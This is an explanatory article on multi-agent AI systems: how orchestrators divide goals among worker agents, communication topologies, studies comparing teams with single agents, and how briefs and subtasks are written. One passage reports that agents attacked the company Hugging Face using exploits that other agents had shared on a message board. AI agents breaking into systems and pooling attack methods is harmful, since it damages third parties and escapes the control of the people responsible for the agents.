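# Multi-agent AI systems: how AI agents divide a goal among themselves, and the risks of their acting on one another's work

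## What a multi-agent AI system is

A multi-agent AI system is a set of two or more AI agents whose work depends on one another's messages, files or actions. An agent here is a large language model that software runs in a loop, so it can act on a computer and respond to the results, unlike a simple chatbot, which only writes replies. Someone gives the system a broad goal, such as "build this application" or "run a campaign on this budget". Typically one agent divides the goal into parts and other agents work on them, often at the same time and using one another's output.

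Multi-agent systems are best established in research and programming. Research tools send several agents to search the web at once, and coding tools start extra agents for parts of a job. Other uses were still uncommon in mid-2026. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted people from insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and agent start-ups. They found many organisations that used several agents but hardly any that had deliberately connected them, except in coding tools.

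### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and writes text. The rest of an agent is ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness assembles the model's input, processes its output, runs the tools and keeps track of the job's progress. A tool is any program that the model can call through the harness, such as a web search or a command that edits a file.

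Reid and colleagues describe the loop in three steps. The model plans how to make progress, the harness carries out the action the model chose, and the model receives the result as new text to take into account. Then the cycle repeats. A coding agent might run a test, get an error message, change a line and run the test again. The researchers do not count a system without this loop as an agent. They use "planning" to mean producing output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it, without implying anything about understanding or intent.

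The loop also has a compact formal description, from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which begins with the task. The model chooses an action on the basis of that history, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the harness appends both:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. When the history outgrows the window, the harness has to cut something. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the limit for that product as 200,000 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.

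This limit is one of the main reasons for using several agents. Each has its own context window, so a group can read far more than any one of its members, but no member has read everything. Agents share what they have learned only through messages, and each message is a compressed version of the sender's history.

### One request, three context windows

Anthropic's research product uses the most common arrangement, in which an orchestrator divides the goal, assigns the subtasks and combines the results. The agents that receive the subtasks are called workers (many sources say "subagents"), and each worker's written instructions are called its brief.

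In Anthropic's diagram, a user asks for a list of companies working on AI agents in 2025. The orchestrator plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window, because the plan could otherwise be lost if the context is truncated. It might then split the question by type of customer, assigning one worker to agents for programmers and the other to agents for customer service. Each worker independently searches, reads, judges what it has found and searches again, then returns a list. The orchestrator merges the two lists and either starts more workers or stops. A final agent matches the claims in the finished text to sources.

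These agents share little information with one another. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, says that a worker ordinarily starts without any of the orchestrator's conversation. The worker's context window holds some other content, but the brief is all that the orchestrator passes to it, so the worker does not receive a file path or decision that the brief omits. The worker's searches and intermediate results stay in its own window, and Anthropic specifies that only the final message goes back to the orchestrator.

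Suppose the first worker reads that a company closed in the autumn and leaves it off its list. The second worker finds the same company on an older page and includes it. Because the two lists cover different markets, the orchestrator has no reason to question a name that appears on only one of them. It also can't see the page reporting the closure, which is in the first worker's context window. The closed company therefore ends up in the user's answer. A single agent doing both searches would have had both pages in its context window, provided they fit.

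### Who communicates with whom

A system's topology is the pattern of links between its agents. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies, and the table follows their definitions. In the last column, *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the maximum number of steps per agent. The counts are orders of magnitude and exclude the orchestrator's calls.

| Topology | Links | How the parts become one result | Model calls |
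|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to a final collecting step | The step joins the outputs without comparing them | about *nk* |
| Centralised | Orchestrator to each worker | The orchestrator checks and combines, over *r* rounds | about *rnk* |
| Decentralised | Every agent to every other | The agents debate for *d* rounds and seek consensus | about *dnk* |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator to each worker, plus some links between workers | The orchestrator combines, after workers have also exchanged findings | about *rnk*, plus the exchanges between workers |

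Kim and colleagues left voting and cross-checking out of the independent design so that any gain could come only from working in parallel, though real products can add a vote. The research system above is centralised. In its 2025 form, the orchestrator waited for a whole set of workers to finish and could not redirect them in the meantime, and the workers could not coordinate with each other. A drawback of letting all agents talk to one another is that the number of links grows quickly. Ten agents then have forty-five links, compared with ten links for ten workers around an orchestrator.

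Agents can communicate along these links in two ways. An agent can write directly to another agent, or it can change something that others will read later, such as a file, a database, a task list or a message board. The second method is called shared state. Claude Code's "agent teams", which Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still describes as experimental in October 2026, use both. Each agent has a mailbox, and any other agent on the team can write to it by name. The team also shares a task list that marks each item as pending, in progress or completed, and an item can wait for others to finish first. When an agent claims a task, the software uses a file lock to stop a second agent from claiming it at the same moment.

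A direct message has a known sender and a chosen recipient. Anthropic explains that in these teams the harness also tells the recipient that the message came from another agent and not from the user. With shared state, whatever an agent leaves in a file can affect any agent that opens it, perhaps much later. Shared state is still often the better way to pass on a long result. For its research system, Anthropic recommends that workers save reports or code as files and give the orchestrator a reference, because detail gets lost each time an agent retells another's work. Shared state can also link agents that nobody meant to link. Reid and colleagues give the example of two employees' assistants that use the same calendar or document.

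### Whose agents they are, and who divides the work

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the research example, every agent serves the same user and runs inside one company's product. When a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent, there are two principals who want different things.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the rules that any two interacting agents share. Under "singular" governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under "federated" governance, several organisations send agents into a shared setting, such as a marketplace, under agreed terms, and each controls only its own. In open environments, such as the public internet, there is no common authority, and an agent may have no reliable information about the agent it is dealing with. A company can fix a faulty connection between its own agents. If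 the connection is with another company's agent, the first company can fall back on contracts or platform terms, but on the open web it may have no recourse.

Multi-agent systems also differ in who divides the work. In many customer-service systems, people set the route in advance, and a routing agent passes the query to a specialist agent along with the whole original conversation. Often only one agent is active at a time, and Reid and colleagues see little room for misunderstanding in such a hand-off. In the research system, the model divides the work itself. It decides how many workers to start and what to put in each one's brief, and it may start more after reading their results. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, when agent teams are switched on, a team can form even if the user never asked for one.

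A person can review every hand-off in a fixed workflow before it goes live. When the model chooses how to divide the work, there is no division to review until the job is running, and it may change from one run to the next.

### From contract nets to trained teams

The idea of computers delegating to one another is much older than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, considered networks of processors that shared no memory and in which no single processor had enough information to solve the whole problem. A processor with a task to delegate announces what the task is, who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Idle processors rank the announcements and bid on the ones that suit them. The announcer becomes the task's manager and awards the contract, and the winning contractor may split the task again and become a manager itself. Smith demonstrated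 this in a simulation of sensors mapping vehicle traffic, where the bidding took account of both the managers' need for a good spread of sensor types and the sensors' need for the nearest manager. Today's orchestrators do much of the same work, but the messages are different. Smith's had labelled slots in a formal language, so that a processor could check mechanically whether it was eligible to bid, whereas today's agents mostly brief one another in prose.

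In 2023 researchers began to build teams of language models by assigning each copy a scripted role. MetaGPT cast copies of a model as product manager, architect and engineer, and its designers fixed the order in which documents passed between them. Orchestrator-worker products followed in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists Anthropic's research feature, Claude Code and Grok 4 Heavy among the systems then running several copies of a model. Grok 4 Heavy puts several agents on the same task. Many such systems still relied on elaborate prompts, which Epoch AI expected to change. By September 2026 this had changed at least at OpenAI. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews that the company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other.

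### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

An agent's next action depends on its history, and in a multi-agent system other agents write part of that history. A test of one agent alone uses only inputs that the testers wrote or that resulted from the agent's own actions, so it doesn't show how the agent would act on another agent's mistaken summary. Testers can add inputs that imitate other agents' messages, but they have to guess which ones to add, because what the other agents send depends on what this agent sends them.

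Reid and colleagues conclude that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", and that governance should therefore apply to the whole system. The closed company is a small example. The second worker reported what its page contained and the orchestrator merged the lists it had, so each could pass a reasonable test of its own job. Anthropic's engineers met this problem in practice in 2025, when small changes to the orchestrator altered the workers' behaviour in ways they could not predict. Many agents run from one specification also share its flaws, so a mistake that one human employee might make can appear across the whole group at once.

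Interaction between agents can make a system more capable as well as more prone to error. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. One agent's ability to break into systems unaided would have been a poor guide to what the group could do.

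Single-agent tests are still useful, because many of the failures that Reid and colleagues examine are one agent's errors that spread or grow, so fewer errors at the source help. Some remedies from human organisations also apply, such as giving each role only the permissions it needs, or not letting the same role both start and approve a payment. But multi-agent systems differ from human organisations in speed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that existing institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough, and considers it plausible that exchanges between agents will come to outnumber those that involve people. An error can then pass through several agents before anyone has time to step in.

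## Deciding whether a goal needs more than one agent

Instead of building a team, a person can let one agent work for longer, or have several agents each attempt the whole job alone and then keep the best result. Both are simpler, so a team is worth having only if it does better for the same money or in the same time. Many published comparisons don't show whether it does. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) point out in *s3* that a group can look better simply because it runs more agents, even if its members never help one another.

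### What extra agents can add, and what they cost

Speed is the most obvious gain. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) compares one agent with a team of six at planning the movements of robots on two floors. The team met the targets for both floors in 19 of 20 runs and the single agent in 9, and the team's median time was about ten minutes shorter. The job suited a team unusually well because robots on different floors could never collide, so each agent needed to see only its own floor.

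A team can also read more text than fits in one context window, and separate windows may help even when everything would fit in one. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) examines how single agents running Claude Opus 4.6 divided their effort on long tasks. They put the least effort into checking their work and mostly left it to the end, although checking was closely related to success. A separate agent that only checks the work might correct this. But success could also lead to more checking, since an agent whose work is going well has more of its budget left for it.

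Extra agents can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$P(N) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so the real figure is usually lower. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy if a program can score the results and hard if the output is a market report.

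Anthropic has estimated that its multi-agent research system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Coordination can account for a large share of a system's token use. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), a group of agents left to organise itself used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, because its members waited for one another and negotiated over who would pass on what. A group with a designed hub used half as many.

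### One agent or several on the same budget

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four topologies described earlier (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The latest version of the paper covers 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total compute, so the agents in a team had to divide the compute that a single agent could use alone.

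The results varied widely with the task. On financial analysis, a centralised team did 80.8% better than the single agent, a relative gain that would raise a success rate of 30%, for example, to 54%. On web browsing, the decentralised team did 9.2% better. On a planning benchmark set in a crafting game, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent, and the independent agents did worst.

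The financial tasks divide into parts that agents can work on separately. In the planning tasks, each step has to satisfy constraints that earlier steps created, so an agent that knows only part of the history is likely to plan something impossible. Teams also tended to do worse on jobs with many tools, such as office workflows with 16. Kim and colleagues attribute this to dividing the token budget, which leaves each agent too few tokens to handle a complicated set of tools.

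They also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. There is then less left to gain, while coordinating still adds overhead. The 45% comes from a statistical model fitted across very different tasks, so it is a rough average, not a sharp cutoff. The model explains only about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). It is better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations. It can help someone choose between one agent and a team, but it's a poor guide to how much the choice will matter.

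Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) ran a much narrower test in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. They built a team from one small model with 7 billion parameters, in which a planner set subgoals, an executor acted and a critic offered corrections. An automatic search then improved the prompts, with the same number of model calls for the team as for a single agent. On 134 household tasks from the text-based benchmark ALFWorld, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.80).

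Despite the paper's title, the two did not cost the same in the final test. The team made 32.2 model calls per task and the single agent made 18.0, which makes the result worse for the team. But this was a weak kind of team. The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. The three agents also combined their calls into one action at a time, so they could not gain from working in parallel.

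### Dividing the information

A team usually has to divide the information along with the work. To measure what this costs, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 tasks that one agent could usually solve if it had all the facts. They then gave two copies of the same model half of the facts each and let them exchange up to 50 messages. The "tax" is the difference between the two average scores:

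$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{one agent, all facts}} - s_{\text{two agents, half each}}$$

They tested 11 models, running each task 50 times. The weakest models scored roughly half as well in pairs as they did alone. Stronger models lost less, but even the best scored lower in pairs. Scores fell most on tasks about routes and positions, because the two agents had to agree on a coordinate system before they could combine their facts.

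In the failed conversations, agents stated facts that neither of them had, did not ask for the ones they lacked, or accepted the other's answer without working it out again. When Sun and colleagues added instructions against these faults to the prompt, the pairs recovered a substantial part of the loss. The tasks could not have shown much benefit from teamwork, because one agent could already do nearly everything, but they do show that performance suffers when information that would have fitted in one context window is split between two agents.

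The risk that an agent misses information it needs can rise quickly with the size of the team. Suppose an agent needs one fact from every other member, and each transfer succeeds with probability $q$. Jha and colleagues give the chance that the agent gets every fact as $q^{N-1}$, where $N$ is the size of the team. If 90% of transfers succeed, an agent in a team of four gets every fact 73% of the time, and an agent in a team of sixteen only 21% of the time.

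A group's performance also depends on what its agents send one another. In one experiment in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, four agents that forwarded facts to one another scored 0.972, slightly above the 0.942 of a single agent with all the information and the same budget. When agents sent arguments instead, these could mislead even a group member that had every fact.

Some jobs require dividing the information among agents. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put between 3 and 20 agents in an online role-playing game and gave them tasks that no character had the skills to complete alone. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four main models, succeeded on 52.0% of the tasks. The four models averaged 12% on the tasks that depended most on coordination.

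Shu and colleagues also traced which actions contributed to each success. In the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash completed, about 62% of actions contributed, based on its average of 0.320 over all tasks and its 48% failure rate. The paper's conclusion that less than a third of all actions contributed overstates the waste, because its measure counts every action in a failed task as useless. The benchmark shows how hard coordination is, but because a single agent could not attempt these tasks, it doesn't show whether a team is better when one agent would do.

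### Teams against the same number of solo agents

Other researchers found that teams clearly did better than agents working alone on some tasks. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The agents were identical, had no roles or orchestrator, and shared their evidence in a common workspace. A team of three solved as many games as 13 independent agents, and a team of five solved as many as 33. A team also solved one game that no agent solved alone.

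The advantage appeared only after the team had used part of its budget to coordinate, so a small budget could run out before sharing helped. The games also give clear feedback. If one agent reports that a move opened a door, the others can confirm it immediately, whereas it takes longer to confirm that a paragraph is persuasive. Park and colleagues leave open whether communication would help as much where feedback is sparse, noisy or subjective.

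*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, whose members posted notes on a shared forum. All agents ran for 12 hours. The 12 tasks ranged from speeding up code for graphics processors to writing formal proofs, and each had a program that scored every attempt. The best score from the teams was higher than the best from the agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks, and 27% higher on average.

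A simple statistical model explains most of this. If the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ attempts is

$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + a_N\,\sigma$$

Here $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, solo agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should reach about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should reach about 92.1. That is a predicted gain of 12.7%, compared with a measured gain of 17.0%. The model is cruder where many attempts fail completely or hit a ceiling. It correctly predicted the direction of the difference between teams and solo agents on 9 of the 12 tasks.

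Agents working alone give more chances of a lucky result, but their average result is low. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried such a large team, ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. They found that agents tended to copy a teammate's best solution, which spreads a good idea quickly in a small team but draws a large one towards a single approach. They made only one to five runs at each of the larger sizes, so their results don't prove that ten is the best team size.

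A longer session for one agent did not give the same benefit. On the machine-learning task, doubling the session from 6 to 12 hours raised a solo agent's average by less than one point, while having two agents share notes for 6 hours, at the same cost, raised it by 5.4 points. Using a stronger model was a more competitive alternative to adding agents. Teams running Qwen3.8-27B, a much cheaper model, beat five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks at the same total cost. On the other four, the GPT-5.6 Sol agents did at least as well.

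Jha and colleagues showed that agents can be trained to cooperate. Each agent searched its own copy of a maze of rooms and could tell the others which branches were empty. Training rewarded the whole team if any agent found the exit. Communication cut repeated work by nearly half, and the teams beat the same number of solo-trained agents by up to 9.4 percentage points. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, but the comparison was unusually fair because training attempts and tokens per agent were held equal.

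### Paying for speed

Anthropic tested how performance changes with team size for its Claude Opus 5.5 system card, which describes the model's evaluations. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and that adding more agents helped much less. With two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30. The smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly got a similar result sooner.

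Economists describe the trade-off between speed and cost with a parameter called $\lambda$. $N$ workers finish a job $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one, so $\lambda = 1$ means the work divides perfectly. If each worker costs the same per hour, the total cost rises by a factor of $N/N^\lambda = N^{1-\lambda}$. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates $\lambda$ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for human teams.

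| λ | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as fast, 3.2 times the cost | 10 times as fast, 10 times the cost |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as fast, 2.5 times the cost | 15.8 times as fast, 6.3 times the cost |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as fast, 2.0 times the cost | 25.1 times as fast, 4.0 times the cost |

If one agent would take 40 hours to do a job, then at $\lambda = 0.6$ ten agents would take about 10 hours and use about 100 agent-hours. A hundred agents would take about two and a half hours but use about 250 agent-hours. Using the extra 150 agent-hours to finish seven and a half hours sooner may be worthwhile during an outage but wasteful for a report due next week.

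The formula puts no upper limit on speed, but real jobs have one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work on a problem at any given time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and agents duplicate work when they make the same discovery. If two hours of a ten-hour job are steps that each depend on the one before, no number of agents can finish it in less than two hours. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than human ones, since copies can start with identical knowledge, but their ideas are also more alike. Better coordination tools could raise the limit.

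In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a far larger group, of 10,000 agents, had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in a few days. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave most of the credit to the model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the job needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Whether or not the proof holds up, the run can't show how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI did not repeat it with fewer.

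Brown's remark is still compatible with a large gain in speed. At $\lambda = 0.6$, 10,000 agents would be about 250 times as fast as one, so three days of their work would take a single agent about two years. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for that many agents.

### Whether the studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each study held equal.

| Study | Models | Held equal | Result |
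|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Total compute | From 80.8% better to 70.0% worse, depending on the task |
| Dylan and colleagues | One 7B model | Model calls while improving the prompts, but not in the test | No clear difference |
| Sun and colleagues | 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Total information | Pairs usually did worse |
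| Wang and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3.8-27B | Number of agents and hours | Small teams won on 10 of 12 tasks |
| Jha and colleagues | Small Qwen3 models | Training attempts and tokens per agent | Teams won by up to 9.4 points in the maze |
| Anthropic, on Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Elapsed time | 100 agents led at two hours, and smaller groups caught up later |

Kim and colleagues divided one agent's budget among a team, whereas Wang and colleagues gave every member a full 12 hours and compared the team with an equal number of agents working alone. Both results can therefore be true. One agent may be best when the budget covers only one agent's work, but with a budget for a hundred agents, ten small teams may do better than a hundred solo attempts.

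The studies still disagree about orchestrators. In Kim and colleagues' study, the largest gain came from using an orchestrator for financial analysis. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning the work, their teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks in the comparison. A likely reason is that the financial tasks could be split into separate parts, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents were all trying to improve the same kind of solution. Those agents needed one another's discoveries quickly, and an orchestrator made them wait. No study has yet tested this explanation on both kinds of task.

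Some of these results should carry over to the models of late 2026 better than others. Dylan and colleagues' finding is the least likely to carry over, because their small model couldn't benefit from separate roles. AgentWorld mostly tested small, cheap models. The tax that Sun and colleagues measured should be lower for current models, because it fell steadily as models became more capable. Kim and colleagues report that their rankings of arrangements held for newer models that they hadn't used to fit their statistical model, which supports the rankings more than the exact percentages. Few of these studies used models trained to work together, as some of OpenAI's now are.

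Better models also gain less from working in teams. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that were already easy for the model. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports a similar pattern in text-only reasoning, where teams built on weaker models benefited more. Teams in that study also outperformed the single agent when the input text was badly corrupted. Coordination therefore probably requires fewer resources than it used to, and fewer familiar tasks need it.

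### A decision rule

The first step is to run one agent on a sample of typical jobs and record its success rate, time and cost. Twenty jobs give only a rough estimate. Nine successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 66%, so it makes no sense to treat 45% as an exact cut-off.

1. If the single agent is good enough and fast enough, keep it.
2. If it fails at work in which each step depends closely on the last, try a stronger model or better tools before adding agents.
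3. If it fails but a program can score the results reliably, pay for several independent attempts. If these rarely succeed, try small teams that share their findings, and run several such teams before making any one of them larger than about ten.
4. If the job takes too long or the material won't fit in one context window, divide it where the parts need few facts from each other. For ten agents, expect something like four times the speed at two and a half times the cost, and measure the actual figures before adding more.
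5. Before adopting any team, give the same total budget to one agent, or to independent attempts if a program can score them. Keep the team only if it wins on the score, or if the time it saves is worth the extra cost.

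## Breaking a goal into subtasks and assigning them

Once a team of agents looks worthwhile, a person or an orchestrator has to decide what each agent will do. The steps are much the same either way. Suppose a company makes this request: "Recommend the cheapest payroll provider for our 40 staff in Australia and New Zealand. We must be able to leave with a month's notice."

### Turning the goal into conditions for success

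The agent first has to turn the request into a list of conditions that another agent or a person could check at the end. Here the provider must run payroll in both countries, offer a contract that allows a month's notice, and cost no more than any other shortlisted provider that meets those two conditions. Each price and contract term should come with a link to the provider's page.

Writing the list also reveals questions the request left open. "Cheapest" could refer to the monthly fee or to the total for the first year, including set-up charges. The orchestrator can settle this by asking the user now. Otherwise, two workers may interpret the word differently and return figures that aren't comparable.

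*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (October 2026) introduced GAD, a system that attaches such conditions to every subtask as well as to the whole job. Before GAD accepts an agent's claim that a subtask is done, software runs any conditions that take the form of a command, such as a set of program tests. Then a model with a fresh context window reviews the evidence for each condition.

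### Listing the subtasks and their dependencies

One subtask depends on another if it can't start without the other's result. The payroll job might divide like this:

| Task | Hours | Needs | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: choose five providers to compare | 2 | nothing | hour 2 |
| B: work out each provider's price | 3 | A | hour 5 |
| C: check each provider's coverage and contract terms | 5 | A | hour 7 |
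| D: write the recommendation | 1 | B and C | hour 8 |

Engineers draw such a list as a dependency graph, with an arrow between each task and the ones it needs. The arrows must not form a loop, or the tasks in the loop would wait for one another forever. If task $v$ takes $t_v$ hours and needs the tasks in the set $P(v)$, its earliest finishing time is

$$f_v = t_v + \max_{u \in P(v)} f_u$$

One agent needs 2 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 11 hours. Two agents can do B and C at the same time and finish in 8, and a third would have nothing to do. The longest chain, A–C–D, is the critical path, and adding agents cannot bring the total below its 8 hours. B is not on that path, so it can run two hours late without delaying the job, but any delay to C delays the whole job.

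These figures depend on the arrows being right. Suppose each provider sells several plans and only the more expensive ones cover New Zealand. The worker on B can't know which plan to price until C is finished, so the real order is A, C, B, D. That takes 11 hours, and the second agent saves no time. An orchestrator that overlooks this dependency will still get an answer in eight hours, but it will probably be based on the wrong plans' prices. An orchestrator could avoid the problem by having the worker on B price every plan, which can take up to two extra hours without delaying the job.

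The eight-hour limit also applies only to this way of dividing the job. The orchestrator could instead assign each of five workers one provider and ask for its prices and terms. If the eight hours of work in B and C divide evenly among them, each worker needs 1.6 hours and the whole job takes 4.6 hours. The worker who learns which plan covers New Zealand also looks up its price, so the hidden dependency is now within one agent's work instead of between two agents.

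### Dividing by role or by information

Many early systems divided work by role, with a planner, a coder and a reviewer. The alternative is to group the parts of a job that require the same knowledge. In the payroll example, a division by role would have a researcher read the contracts, an analyst compare them and a writer recommend one. The analyst and the writer would each depend on the previous agent's summary. With one agent per provider, the agent that reads a contract also interprets it.

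*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several arrangements on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. A single agent in a plain loop completed 57.3% of them, workers that a main agent started as needed completed 52.8%, and a team with fixed roles, modelled on MetaGPT, completed 46.1%. On 51 hard programming tasks, however, the workers started as needed completed only 17.6%, compared with 31.4% for the team with fixed roles, so getting rid of fixed roles does not always improve a team's results.

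The researchers also used another model, GPT-5.5, to audit six multi-agent designs on 45 tasks. Between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them, depending on the design, and the rate was highest in the designs that compressed messages most. New workers often lacked background, and their tool calls failed up to 2.3 times as often in their first two steps as they did later. A sender that doesn't know what the recipient needs can't easily judge what to leave out.

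Some roles still make sense. A reviewer can benefit from not having seen the reasoning that led to a mistake, which is why GAD gives its reviewer a fresh context. Roles can also help when a user wants several opinions. *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes agents reviewing a product launch in the roles of a product manager, a sceptical investor and a head of customer success. Moonshot AI presents this as a way to avoid groupthink, but if all three agents run on the same model, they may still overlook the same problem.

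### Writing the brief

While building the research system it described in June 2025, Anthropic concluded that each worker's brief needs an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. At first the system's orchestrator wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

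A brief for one of the payroll workers might read:

> The company wants the cheapest payroll provider for 40 staff in Australia and New Zealand, and must be able to leave with a month's notice. Other workers are covering four other providers. You cover Provider 3 only. Find its cheapest plan that runs payroll in both countries and allows a month's notice, and work out the total cost for the first year, including set-up. Use the provider's own price list and contract. Give a link for each fact. If you have not found a price after ten searches, report that and stop.

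The first sentence repeats the whole goal, although the worker has only part of the job. Knowing the goal helps it recognise important facts that nobody thought to ask about, such as a plan to close the New Zealand service next year.

Anthropic's testers noticed that early agents chose pages written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative ones, and the instruction on sources is meant to correct this. The limit on searches is meant to stop agents from continuing to look for sources that do not exist, as some did. Agents also tended to begin with long, specific queries that returned few results, so Anthropic told them to start with short, broad ones.

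### Choosing models and tools, and setting limits

An orchestrator's mistakes can affect every worker, which is a reason to use the strongest model for that role. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the workers. But choosing too weak a model for the workers can be a poor way to save money. Moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the token budget for Sonnet 3.7 did.

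A worker also needs tools that reach the right information. A web search won't find a decision that exists only in a company's chat messages. The tools need good descriptions too. Anthropic had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description, and later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. A worker should not get tools it doesn't need, such as one for signing contracts when its task is to compare payroll prices.

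Limits on the number of agents and steps matter because Anthropic found that its models were poor at judging how much effort a question deserved. Early versions started 50 workers for simple queries. Anthropic therefore wrote rules into the orchestrator's prompt:

- for a simple fact, one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls;
- for a direct comparison, 2 to 4 workers making 10 to 15 calls each;
- for complex research, possibly more than 10 workers with clearly separate responsibilities.

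On Anthropic's internal test, this system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer, while the team divided the work among its workers and succeeded. The task is nearly ideal for dividing up, since a worker can find one company's board without knowing any other's.

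The comparison did not control for token use. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and the team used about 15 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. In Anthropic's analysis of a different test, BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore have come from using more tokens. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

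### Combining the results and replanning

Combining accurate results can still produce a wrong answer. For example, a recommendation based on five accurate reports on payroll providers could be wrong if three of the reports include sales tax in their prices and two don't. To guard against this, GAD checks the parent task against its own conditions, even when every subtask has passed.

When a subtask fails, the dependency graph shows what has to be done again. If a worker can't find one provider's prices, the other four reports are still usable, and the orchestrator can send a new worker or tell the user about the gap. If all five providers turn out to require a year's notice, the shortlist was wrong and the work has to go back to A. Checking the notice periods first would have been better, because that is quick and can rule out a provider before anyone looks up its prices.

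Anthropic's system saves regular checkpoints so that it can resume from where an error occurred, because starting again is expensive and frustrating for users. Anthropic also found that agents adapted surprisingly well when told that a tool was failing.

In GAD, one agent starts the whole job without a full plan. It can ask to divide the job only after taking at least one step that it can cite as a reason. The request lists each subtask, its conditions and the results it needs. A rule-based controller with no language model rejects requests that would create a loop or exceed the budget. If one way of dividing the job fails, the agent can try another.

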